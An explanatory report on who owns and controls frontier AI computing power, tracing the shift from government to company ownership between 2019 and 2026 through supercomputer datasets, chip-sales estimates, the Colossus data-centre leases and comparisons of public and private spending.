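# Do States or Companies Drive Frontier AI Development? Who Owns the Computing Power, and Why

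## What does it mean to drive AI development, and how is computing power counted?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do most of this work. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. Governments also pay for research, buy AI services, regulate the companies and compete with other governments for the lead. Observers disagree about whether governments or companies drive development. Some think competition between nations, above all the United States and China, pushes the companies forward. Others think the companies are racing one another to survive while governments try to keep up.

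In 2019 governments and universities owned most of the world's known AI supercomputing power, but by 2025 companies owned about four fifths of it. That figure depends on the definition of an AI supercomputer and the unit used to measure computing power. Ownership is also only one of the things that "driving" AI development might mean.

### Why compute matters

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models, or the amount of it that a developer uses. Training builds a model by processing an enormous body of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model each time a user makes a request.

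Training and inference put different demands on hardware. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so one slow chip or connection delays the whole run. Inference handles many separate requests, so the chips processing them can work more or less independently.

Developers have made models more capable in large part by using more compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, or roughly 5,500-fold over the six years. Final training runs use only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In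 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. A developer that runs short of compute must therefore choose between testing ideas, training its next model and serving existing customers.

AI compute and frontier AI compute are different quantities, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and to uses such as social media recommender systems.

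### Speed and precision

The usual measure of a machine's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it can perform per second. Pilz and colleagues take the maximum speed that the manufacturer advertises for each chip and add it up over all the chips in a system. Real workloads run slower. To get from speed to the compute of a training run, one multiplies three things:

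compute (FLOP) = peak speed (FLOP/s) × share of the peak achieved × running time (seconds)

Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 40% of the computing system's peak speed. At that rate, a system with a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, and a 16-bit number holds three or four. Scientists who simulate weather or nuclear explosions generally want 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up over the many repeated steps. AI models can use much less precise numbers, since an output depends on billions of them together and no single one has to be exact. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. Over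 the period that Pilz and colleagues study, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and partly on to 8-bit.

The Top500, the long-running list of the world's fastest supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI computing power because it ranks machines by their 64-bit speed and relies on owners to submit their systems voluntarily.

### What counts as an AI supercomputer

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus that can support the training of large AI models. It must contain AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs, and when it starts up it must have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The threshold rises as the leading system grows, so a system that would have been among the largest in 2019 could fall below it a few years later. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 chips, so a new one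 needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of them.

The one-campus rule counts data centres in different places as separate systems, even when a company links them for a single training run. Pilz and colleagues expect more of this linking as electricity becomes scarce. Their definition also relies on the chips' theoretical performance. Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, has since renamed it a database of "GPU clusters" (a GPU is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) and notes that some clusters lack the networking for the most demanding AI work. For current use, it now recommends a newer dataset on data centres instead.

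Large numbers of FLOP/s are hard to picture, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Pilz and colleagues use two definitions of H100e. The first compares systems by their 16-bit speed. The second, which they use to compare countries, takes each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support, normally the fastest, and divides it by the 8-bit speed of an H100. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that matches it at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100 under the first definition and half of one under the second.

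The choice of numerical precision can greatly change national comparisons. As of March 2025, the Chinese systems in the dataset totaled 110,000 H100e and the American ones 850,000, both counted by fastest precision. Pilz and colleagues also give totals in FLOP/s, apparently at 16 bits, of 1.9 × 10²⁰ for China and 9.1 × 10²⁰ for the United States. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, so these totals equal roughly 190,000 and 910,000 H100e. The American lead is nearly eightfold by fastest precision but less than fivefold by the FLOP/s totals.

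Several more recent estimates have a different source of uncertainty because they are calculated from electrical capacity. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that into about 1.7 million H100e, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 million, by making assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using.

### Four questions about driving

Driving AI development could mean paying for it, deciding what to build and when, owning the machines, or being able to stop the work. Different people can fill these roles, so it is better to ask about each one separately.

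*Who pays?* Most of the money appears in company accounts as capital expenditure (capex), spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies, which in the United States are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their money comes from customers, lenders and shareholders. Governments can also pay, through research budgets, subsidies and contracts.

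*Who decides?* Whoever pays for AI development may not make the decisions. An investor, for example, may fund a company but let its managers choose which model to build. Managers may also feel that existential pressure leaves them little choice. Existential pressure here means a company's belief that falling behind in AI would destroy it or its main business, not a risk of human extinction. Governments make their own decisions when they pursue sovereign AI, which means government-backed efforts to have computing power or models under national control.

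Pilz and colleagues classify a computing system as private if a company owns it, public if a government body or university owns it, and mixed if it has both kinds of owner or if a government supplied more than 25% of the money for a private project. The owner of a system is not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they rely on and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and its frontier laboratory probably used less than half of that. Public bodies can also rent, so a falling public share of ownership does not necessarily mean that government scientists have less computing power to work with.

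Control here means the power to start, redirect or halt what a machine does. Contracts divide this power between the machine's owner and the tenant who rents it. Outsiders can also hold some of it, including a utility that supplies the electricity, an agency that issues permits, or a government that uses export controls to limit sales of AI chips, or the tools that make them, to other countries. Such a veto is a limited power, since an agency that can refuse a permit cannot make a company train a better model.

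### One data centre, several answers

Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in 2026 and turned it into SpaceXAI. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Musk's Grok, announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the size as more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists the chips as a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. Because some of these are faster than an H100, Epoch AI counts the site as about 300,000 H100e.

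The rental changed who used the machine but not who owned it. It did not affect statistics on public and private ownership, since both parties are companies, but a ranking of laboratories by the compute they use would have to move a sizeable block from one rival to another.

Both sides had practical reasons for the deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold. Musk wrote that he could spare Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2 nearby. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a less flattering account from Bloomberg, in which SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its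 other data centres. The two accounts are compatible. Tom's Hardware argued that the mixture of chips made the site awkward for training but still quite usable for inference, and Anthropic said it wanted the capacity for its Claude subscribers. In March 2025, Colossus 1 had topped the ranking of AI supercomputers by peak speed.

SpaceX chose the site and the chips and put up the buildings. Anthropic decides which work to run there and pays the rent. The original price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the passage of SpaceX's share prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced, and it also covered some capacity at Colossus 2. Later amendments enlarged the arrangement. International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported in November 2026 that, according to Anthropic's filing, the ceiling was $120.5 billion and the monthly payment would be about $3.1 billion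 once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

In May, Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease that either company could then cancel with 90 days' notice. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". Neither company can cancel the amended agreements until January and March 2027, after which the 90-day notice applies. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), this moved the earliest possible notice from about August 2026 to January 2027.

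Musk has claimed a wider power, writing that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release did not include this condition, and Euronews (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract, so it is safer to treat it as a public statement than as a legal right. Using any such power would also cost SpaceX revenue. A single customer, identified by Bloomberg's source as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

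Public authorities have a different kind of control, over electricity and air pollution. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, supplies the Memphis utility that serves the site. The TVA's board approved the supply in November 2024. Its chief executive told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the TVA had an obligation to serve and could not refuse, but could set the timing and conditions, including a programme for xAI to cut its consumption at peak times.

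The Shelby County Health Department issues permits for the site's gas turbines. In July 2025, when the data centre had been operating for about a year, the department allowed xAI to run 15 turbines under a permit that expires on 2 January 2027 (Belanger, 2025, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*). International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* reports, citing the Southern Environmental Law Center, that xAI had used as many as 35 turbines without permits and removed the unpermitted ones only after the Law Center gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Public bodies govern the site's grid power and permits, but they acted slowly on Colossus 1 and mostly by imposing conditions.

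Public bodies also disagree with one another. At Colossus 2, Mississippi's regulators let portable turbines run for up to a year without air permits, and the NAACP sued in April 2026. The US Justice Department then sided with xAI. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court rejected that request in October. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that on 30 October the judge also denied the company's own motion to dismiss and held that the turbines did need permits. The company had said in August that it would replace them with a permitted power plant, which could take a year or more.

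## Who owns the largest AI computing systems?

Companies own nearly all of the largest AI computing systems, but until about 2023 the largest known systems belonged to national laboratories and state computing centres. Researchers have measured this change both by listing individual machines and by working out who bought the world's AI chips.

### Ownership from 2019 to 2025

The longest record is the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled from public sources. They ran automated web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of possible systems from the results, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They added machines from the TOP500 and from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and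 Hong Kong. The resulting dataset has about 500 systems from the study period and 225 older ones. To analyze ownership, they dropped planned, duplicate and doubtful entries, which left 470.

At the start of 2019, companies owned a little under 40% of the computing power in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By March 2025, companies owned about 80% and governments and universities about 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership. These shares are based on each chip's 16-bit speed. If each chip is measured at its fastest precision instead, the companies' 2025 share rises to about 85%.

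Ownership of the largest individual machines also shifted toward companies. Pilz and colleagues fitted separate growth trends for company and public systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9) and the leading public ones 1.9-fold (1.6 to 2.2). The p-value for the difference is 0.022, so a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if both sectors were growing at the same rate.

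The table shows the largest known system at each date, with H100-equivalents calculated from 16-bit speed.

| Date | System | Owner | Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | H100e | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019, June 2020 | Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US) | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 3,492 | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ | 6,008 | unknown |
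| June 2022, June 2023 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US) | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 14,566 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 24,576 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | $7 billion |

Colossus 1 was about 57 times as fast as Summit. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit ten times the speed shown here. That must be a misprint, because the main text says Colossus was over 50 times as fast.)

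Summit's designers built it for many kinds of science, and Pilz and colleagues warn that the early leaders mostly did scientific research rather than large training runs. Summit's place at the top in 2019 therefore does not mean that the US government led the world in training AI models. Governments owned the machines best suited to training large models before many people wanted to train them.

### Do the growth rates match the shares?

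Epoch AI gives growth rates for each sector's total computing power as well as for its largest machines. The private total grew 2.7-fold a year and the public total 1.8-fold. Starting with 40 units of private computing power and 60 of public, six years of growth gives:

private: 40 × 2.7⁶ ≈ 15,500

public: 60 × 1.8⁶ ≈ 2,040

private share: 15,500 ÷ (15,500 + 2,040) ≈ 88%

This is higher than the reported 80%, and about half of the gap arises because the calculation leaves out systems in mixed ownership, which made up roughly 5% of the total in 2025. Excluding them raises the companies' share from 80% to 84% (80 out of 95).

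Rounding explains some of the rest. Rates of 2.65 and 1.84, which would round to the published figures, give about 86%. Small differences in the rates matter because the calculation compounds them six times. A growth rate fitted to a whole period also may not match the first and last years exactly.

By the same arithmetic, public computing power grew about 34-fold in six years, but its share fell because private computing power grew nearly 390-fold.

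### What the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20% of the computing power that fits their definition. Coverage varies widely by owner, at about 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud division and zero for Apple. They found between 20 and 37% of all the H100s Nvidia had produced, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, because Google says very little about where it installs them. With so much missing, adding one large system can noticeably change the shares.

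For example, the table shows Meta in the lead in June 2024 with a system of about 25,000 H100e. Epoch AI's separate, later list of record-holding data centres shows Google's Papillion site with about 80,000 H100e in August 2024. Epoch counts neighbouring buildings together, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Still, Google may have been well ahead of Meta without appearing in the table.

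Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably understates the companies' share. Public machines make up 15% of the dataset. If the dataset included every public machine in the world but only 10 to 20% of all computing power, public machines would make up only 1.5 to 3% of the world total. The real figure should be somewhat higher, since the researchers must have missed some public machines too.

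### Who bought the chips

Epoch AI's newer estimates avoid much of this problem because they include a company's chips even if it doesn't disclose its data centres. Epoch estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have delivered, mostly from the revenue that chip vendors report, and then assigns the chips to owners.

Assigning chips to owners still takes some guesswork. Epoch AI relies on Nvidia's statements about its customers, for example that the five largest brought in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. It uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, then checks the result against their capital expenditure. It assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, the companies that designed them. Some of the evidence is thin, and for Oracle's purchases in 2024 Epoch had only one estimate, from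 a research firm.

By this method, Epoch AI finds that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese customers together had just over 5%, not counting chips smuggled past export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI has no separate category for governments. It puts the US national laboratories under "Other", along with businesses that buy their own chips and "neoclouds", which are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that specialise in AI. Its "China" category covers customers based in mainland China, whether state or private. Sovereign AI projects outside the United States accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of that hardware.

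The figures can still be used to set an upper limit on public ownership. Excluding the hyperscalers and the Chinese customers leaves about 24% of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 550,000 H100e at its two Colossus sites, or nearly 3% of the total, and Epoch thinks CoreWeave probably owned more. That leaves at most about 18% for public bodies outside China, which they share with dozens of smaller cloud companies and many other businesses. This limit is much higher than the 1.5 to 3% calculated above, but it does not depend on owners announcing their systems.

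### Who uses them

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100e, median estimate | 90% interval | Who owns most of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
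| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its chips between its frontier AI lab and its other businesses. Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers, and both companies use many to choose which ads and posts to show users.

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world total depends on how many chips were running. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter, which would leave about 16 million in operation and put the five developers' share at 38%. If the delay were two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running and the share would be 51%. These developers therefore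 probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

Their share was also probably growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

### The largest machines in 2026

The largest public machine is small compared with these totals. El Capitan belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory. Pilz and colleagues found that in March 2025 it was the largest known public AI supercomputer and had 22% of the performance of Colossus 1. That equals about 44,000 H100s, or roughly 0.2% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that sellers had delivered by the end of 2025.

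The comparison has become more lopsided since then. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* published Epoch AI's ranking of the largest data centres in November 2026:

| Data centre | Location | Company | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,100,000 |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (Anthropic is the user) | 818,000 |
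| Fairwater Atlanta | Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 |
| Nusajaya | Johor, Malaysia | DayOne | 584,000 |

El Capitan has about 4% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The world's largest single site is now about five times as powerful as Colossus 1 was when it led the ranking in March 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Amazon's New Carlisle site, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have all held the record.

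Larger public machines are on the way, including two at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. China's sites are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the size of Colossus 2.

These are estimates, and the order depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first on 6 November, with about 1,037 megawatts in operation, compared with 946 at Colossus 2. But New Carlisle has less computing power, with about 790 H100e per megawatt compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Another version of Epoch AI's data lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which would put it first on both measures. The two versions probably date from different weeks, as SpaceXAI is still expanding the site.

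Sources also disagree about which system is second. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, which also used Epoch's November data, named Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as the two largest, with 2.1 million H100e between them. Abilene does not appear in Kiplinger's top five. Oracle owns the chips there, so the disagreement does not affect the balance between public and private ownership.

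Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and the companies' own claims can be higher. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, Musk said in September that 550,000 chips were already working at Colossus 2. That many of the planned chips would equal about 1.4 million H100e, based on Epoch's older dataset, but Epoch's estimate for November was 1.1 million.

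The data centres in these rankings differ slightly from the AI supercomputers in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. Epoch groups buildings within about 10 kilometres of one another if they have the same owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Some sites may therefore be unable to run one training job across all their chips. This could reduce a particular site's lead over El Capitan, but Colossus 2's computing power would have to be 25 times smaller to match El Capitan's.

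### Why the TOP500 gives a different picture

Judged by the TOP500 alone, governments still own the most powerful computers and China is in front. In the latest list, published on 16 November (TOP500, 2026), public research centres held the first five places. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, came first. El Capitan, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, all at American national laboratories, came second to fourth. JUPITER Booster, at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre, came fifth.

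The list's 64-bit test, Linpack, measures how fast a computer solves a huge system of linear equations. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and El Capitan reached 1.809 exaflops. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* gives the combined speed of all 500 machines as 19.57 exaflops, so the top five account for about 38% of the total.

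A good Linpack score does not make a machine good at AI. Pilz and colleagues compared Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, which are seventh and ninth on the current list, and found that Eagle was only about 1.3 times as fast on Linpack. With 8-bit numbers, Eagle's theoretical speed was nearly seven times Fugaku's, because Eagle has AI chips and Fugaku does not.

LineShine also has no AI chips and runs entirely on Chinese-designed general-purpose processors, with 13.8 million cores. It gets 3.6 times faster when the test allows less precise numbers, a smaller gain than machines with AI chips achieve. Tom's Hardware reports that it came fourth in that version of the test. Its speed there works out to about 8 exaflops, while Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100e, has a theoretical 16-bit speed of about 1,100 exaflops. The real gap is smaller, because LineShine's speed was measured, but it is still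 very large. Experts who spoke to Reuters (2026) thought that LineShine's rank might be better evidence of China's wish to appear self-sufficient in computing than of its position in AI.

Voluntary entry also distorts the list. Running Linpack on a large AI system takes it away from paying work, and publishing the result reveals its size to competitors, so most of the large cloud companies' machines are missing. A few companies do take part, and the list includes Eagle and two machines owned by the Italian energy company Eni. But none of the data centres in Epoch's November ranking appears in the top ten.

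Some public machines are also missing from the TOP500 list. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* notes that neither the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois nor China's national laboratories submit results. China stopped entering its fastest machines in about 2021 or 2022, after the United States had placed export restrictions on several Chinese supercomputing organisations. The trade publication insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several unlisted exaflop-class machines. LineShine is the only large Chinese machine to have joined the list since then. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones, but this ratio depends on who submits results as well as who has computers.

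Only 27 of the list's 500 systems were new in November, the fewest since it began in 1993. The organisers themselves, quoted by ITPro, attribute this to growth shifting to "AI factories", meaning the hyperscalers' huge data centres, and cite Epoch's 71% figure.

### Secret and classified machines

Secrecy can make either the private or the public share look too small in the ownership figures. Companies hide machines from competitors, while governments hide military and intelligence machines, and China also discloses little about some of its civilian ones.

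The first effect shows up in any list of sites. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks Nvidia's chips by owner and notes that the figures for national machines are exact, while those for private ones are estimates. By July 2026 it had found about 461,000 working chips of the H100's generation. Nvidia had probably shipped at least 2.5 million H100s by the end of 2024, so the index had located fewer than one in five. It also still listed roughly 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 as being installed, less than three months before Musk claimed that 550,000 were running.

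The size of the second effect is harder to judge because nobody outside government can count classified machines, but sales data limit how large it could be. If a government bought its chips from Nvidia or AMD, Epoch's sales totals already include them, and the ceiling of about 18% for public bodies outside China applies to its classified machines too.

This ceiling doesn't cover chips that a state designs for its own use, such as LineShine's processors. China's unlisted machines probably use chips of this kind. The one in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, Sunway OceanLight, is equal to about 6,000 H100s, so ten more of that size would add only 60,000 H100e. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. To match that, governments would need about 70 hidden machines as large as Colossus 1. At 300 megawatts each, these would draw about 21 gigawatts, and power stations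 and cooling equipment on that scale would be very difficult to hide from satellites.

Secrecy probably makes the companies' share for 2025 look smaller than it is. The figures for 2019 are much less certain. The largest known machine at that time was equal to only about 3,500 H100s, so a handful of unreported systems could have changed the balance. Google was already using its own chips, and the dataset contains very few of them. Governments and universities certainly owned most of the known AI supercomputing power in 2019, but companies may have owned more than 40% of the total, perhaps even a majority.

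## Why did companies overtake governments in computing power?

Companies overtook governments mainly by buying many more chips. The chips in public machines improved as quickly as the companies' chips, and national laboratories probably paid less for each one. The main question is therefore why companies kept multiplying their spending on AI hardware while governments raised theirs slowly.

### More chips or better chips?

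An AI supercomputer can be faster because it has more chips or because each chip is faster. Pilz and colleagues find that the two contributed about equally among machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total speed grew about 2.5-fold a year. Similarly, Colossus 1 had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit (200,000 compared with 27,648) and each chip was about 7.9 times as fast, which together made Colossus 1 57 times as fast.

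Company and public machines grew in different ways, however. The table shows yearly growth for the leading machines of each kind, using 8-bit speed. It covers the period from July 2021, when enough machines could do 8-bit arithmetic, to March 2025.

| | Companies | Governments and universities | Company rate ÷ public rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the machine | 3.17 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Number of chips | 2.14 | 1.20 | 1.78 |
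| Speed per chip | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Hardware cost | 2.39 | 1.34 | 1.78 |

Speed per chip grew at the same rate in both sectors, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of chips. The gap widened 1.77-fold a year, or about eightfold over this period.

There are few machines in each group, but the 90% confidence intervals for annual growth in chip numbers don't overlap (1.85- to 2.47-fold for companies, 0.96- to 1.49-fold for public machines). Measuring each machine at its fastest precision, from 2019 onward, gives a similar result. The number of chips grew 1.83-fold a year in company machines and 1.11-fold in public ones, while speed per chip grew slightly faster in public machines (1.75-fold against 1.65-fold).

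This makes sense because chip manufacturers sold to both sectors. Summit ran on Nvidia's V100 chip, which supplied more than 90% of the computing power in the dataset between 2019 and 2021.

The cost figures support the same conclusion, but they aren't independent evidence. Most of the reported prices that Pilz and colleagues had were for public machines. For machines without a reported price, they multiplied the number of chips by a typical price per chip, so the estimated cost necessarily rises with the number of chips.

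Companies don't seem to have got more computing power for their money either. The government's El Capitan cost about $600 million and had 22% of the speed of Colossus 1, which cost an estimated $7 billion. El Capitan therefore provided about 2.6 times as much speed per dollar. One reason may be that national laboratories get large discounts. Pilz and colleagues cite a trade report implying that Oak Ridge paid close to half price for Summit's chips, and that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as the laboratories.

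The cost estimates have a 90% interval of about a factor of three in either direction, so El Capitan's advantage per dollar could be an estimation error. The difference in total cost is less likely to be an error, since even at the bottom of that range Colossus 1 would have cost about $2.2 billion, nearly four times as much as El Capitan.

### The investment cycle

Pilz and colleagues attribute the companies' spending to a cycle. Larger computing systems produced more capable AI, which attracted users and investors, whose money paid for still larger systems. They date the start of this cycle to the early 2020s, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model that could write fluent text, and GitHub turned the technology into Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Before that, the largest machines were mostly scientific instruments, which made no money to fund their successors.

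There is good evidence that users brought in money, which companies spent on chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The power capacity of the data centres OpenAI used grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Chips also improved, so OpenAI's computing power grew even more, by about 17-fold.

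Anthropic has gone through this cycle even faster. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, and in May it rented Colossus 1. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

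It is harder to show that the larger systems caused the new revenue. AI developers were also improving their algorithms, training data and products, and a company whose product was already selling well would have bought more compute anyway. Sales and compute would then rise together even if the extra compute did little to improve the models. The earlier evidence on training compute makes it unlikely that this fully explains the pattern, but the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how much of the new revenue came from the extra compute.

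The boom that followed ChatGPT also came too late to explain the whole change. Leading company machines grew faster than public ones over the whole period from 2019 to early 2025, and ChatGPT appeared nearly four years into it. The boom can explain why a company machine took first place from Frontier between June 2023 and June 2024, but not what companies bought in 2019 or 2020, when they already owned a little under 40% of the known computing power.

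Much of that earlier buying, and a good deal of the later buying, was probably for uses other than chatbots. Cloud companies were renting out chips, and social media companies were using them to rank posts and advertisements. These businesses also gave the hyperscalers profits to spend when the boom came. The cycle therefore explains OpenAI and Anthropic well, because they depend on customers and investors for their money, but it explains Google and Meta less completely, because they could start with the profits of older businesses.

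### Comparing the money

Companies far outspend governments on computing by any measure, although the most quoted figures don't compare like with like. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP, enough to buy more than 1,100 machines at El Capitan's price. Other counts are higher. Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned capital spending of about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025.

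Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $20.4 billion in US federal contracts, grants and similar agreements for AI from 2013 to 2024. It puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, 14 times as much.

Comparing twelve years of federal awards with one year of private investment understates the yearly difference. Federal awards grew quickly to about $5.9 billion in 2024, but private investment in 2025 was nearly 50 times that.

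Neither total measures spending on computers. Grants make up $15.9 billion of the public total, and most of that money comes from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation. The median grant is $304,000. Colossus 1 cost roughly $35,000 per chip, including servers and networking, so at that price the median grant would buy about nine chips if spent entirely on hardware.

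The public total also seems to omit the most relevant public machines, Frontier and El Capitan, which the Energy Department's laboratories own. Contracts and other non-grant agreements came to $4.6 billion over the twelve years, and each agency other than Defense, Treasury and Veterans Affairs accounted for less than 5% of that. The Energy Department's share was therefore below $230 million, less than half the price of either machine. One likely reason is that Stanford HAI counts only awards in which AI-related activity appears, and only the money committed after it first appears. A supercomputer that a laboratory bought for general science might never qualify.

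The figures come from public procurement records, so they presumably leave out secret contracts and tax breaks as well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre implies that typical state tax incentives are worth more than $300 million over the site's life. Some public money therefore helps to build machines that appear in the statistics as entirely private.

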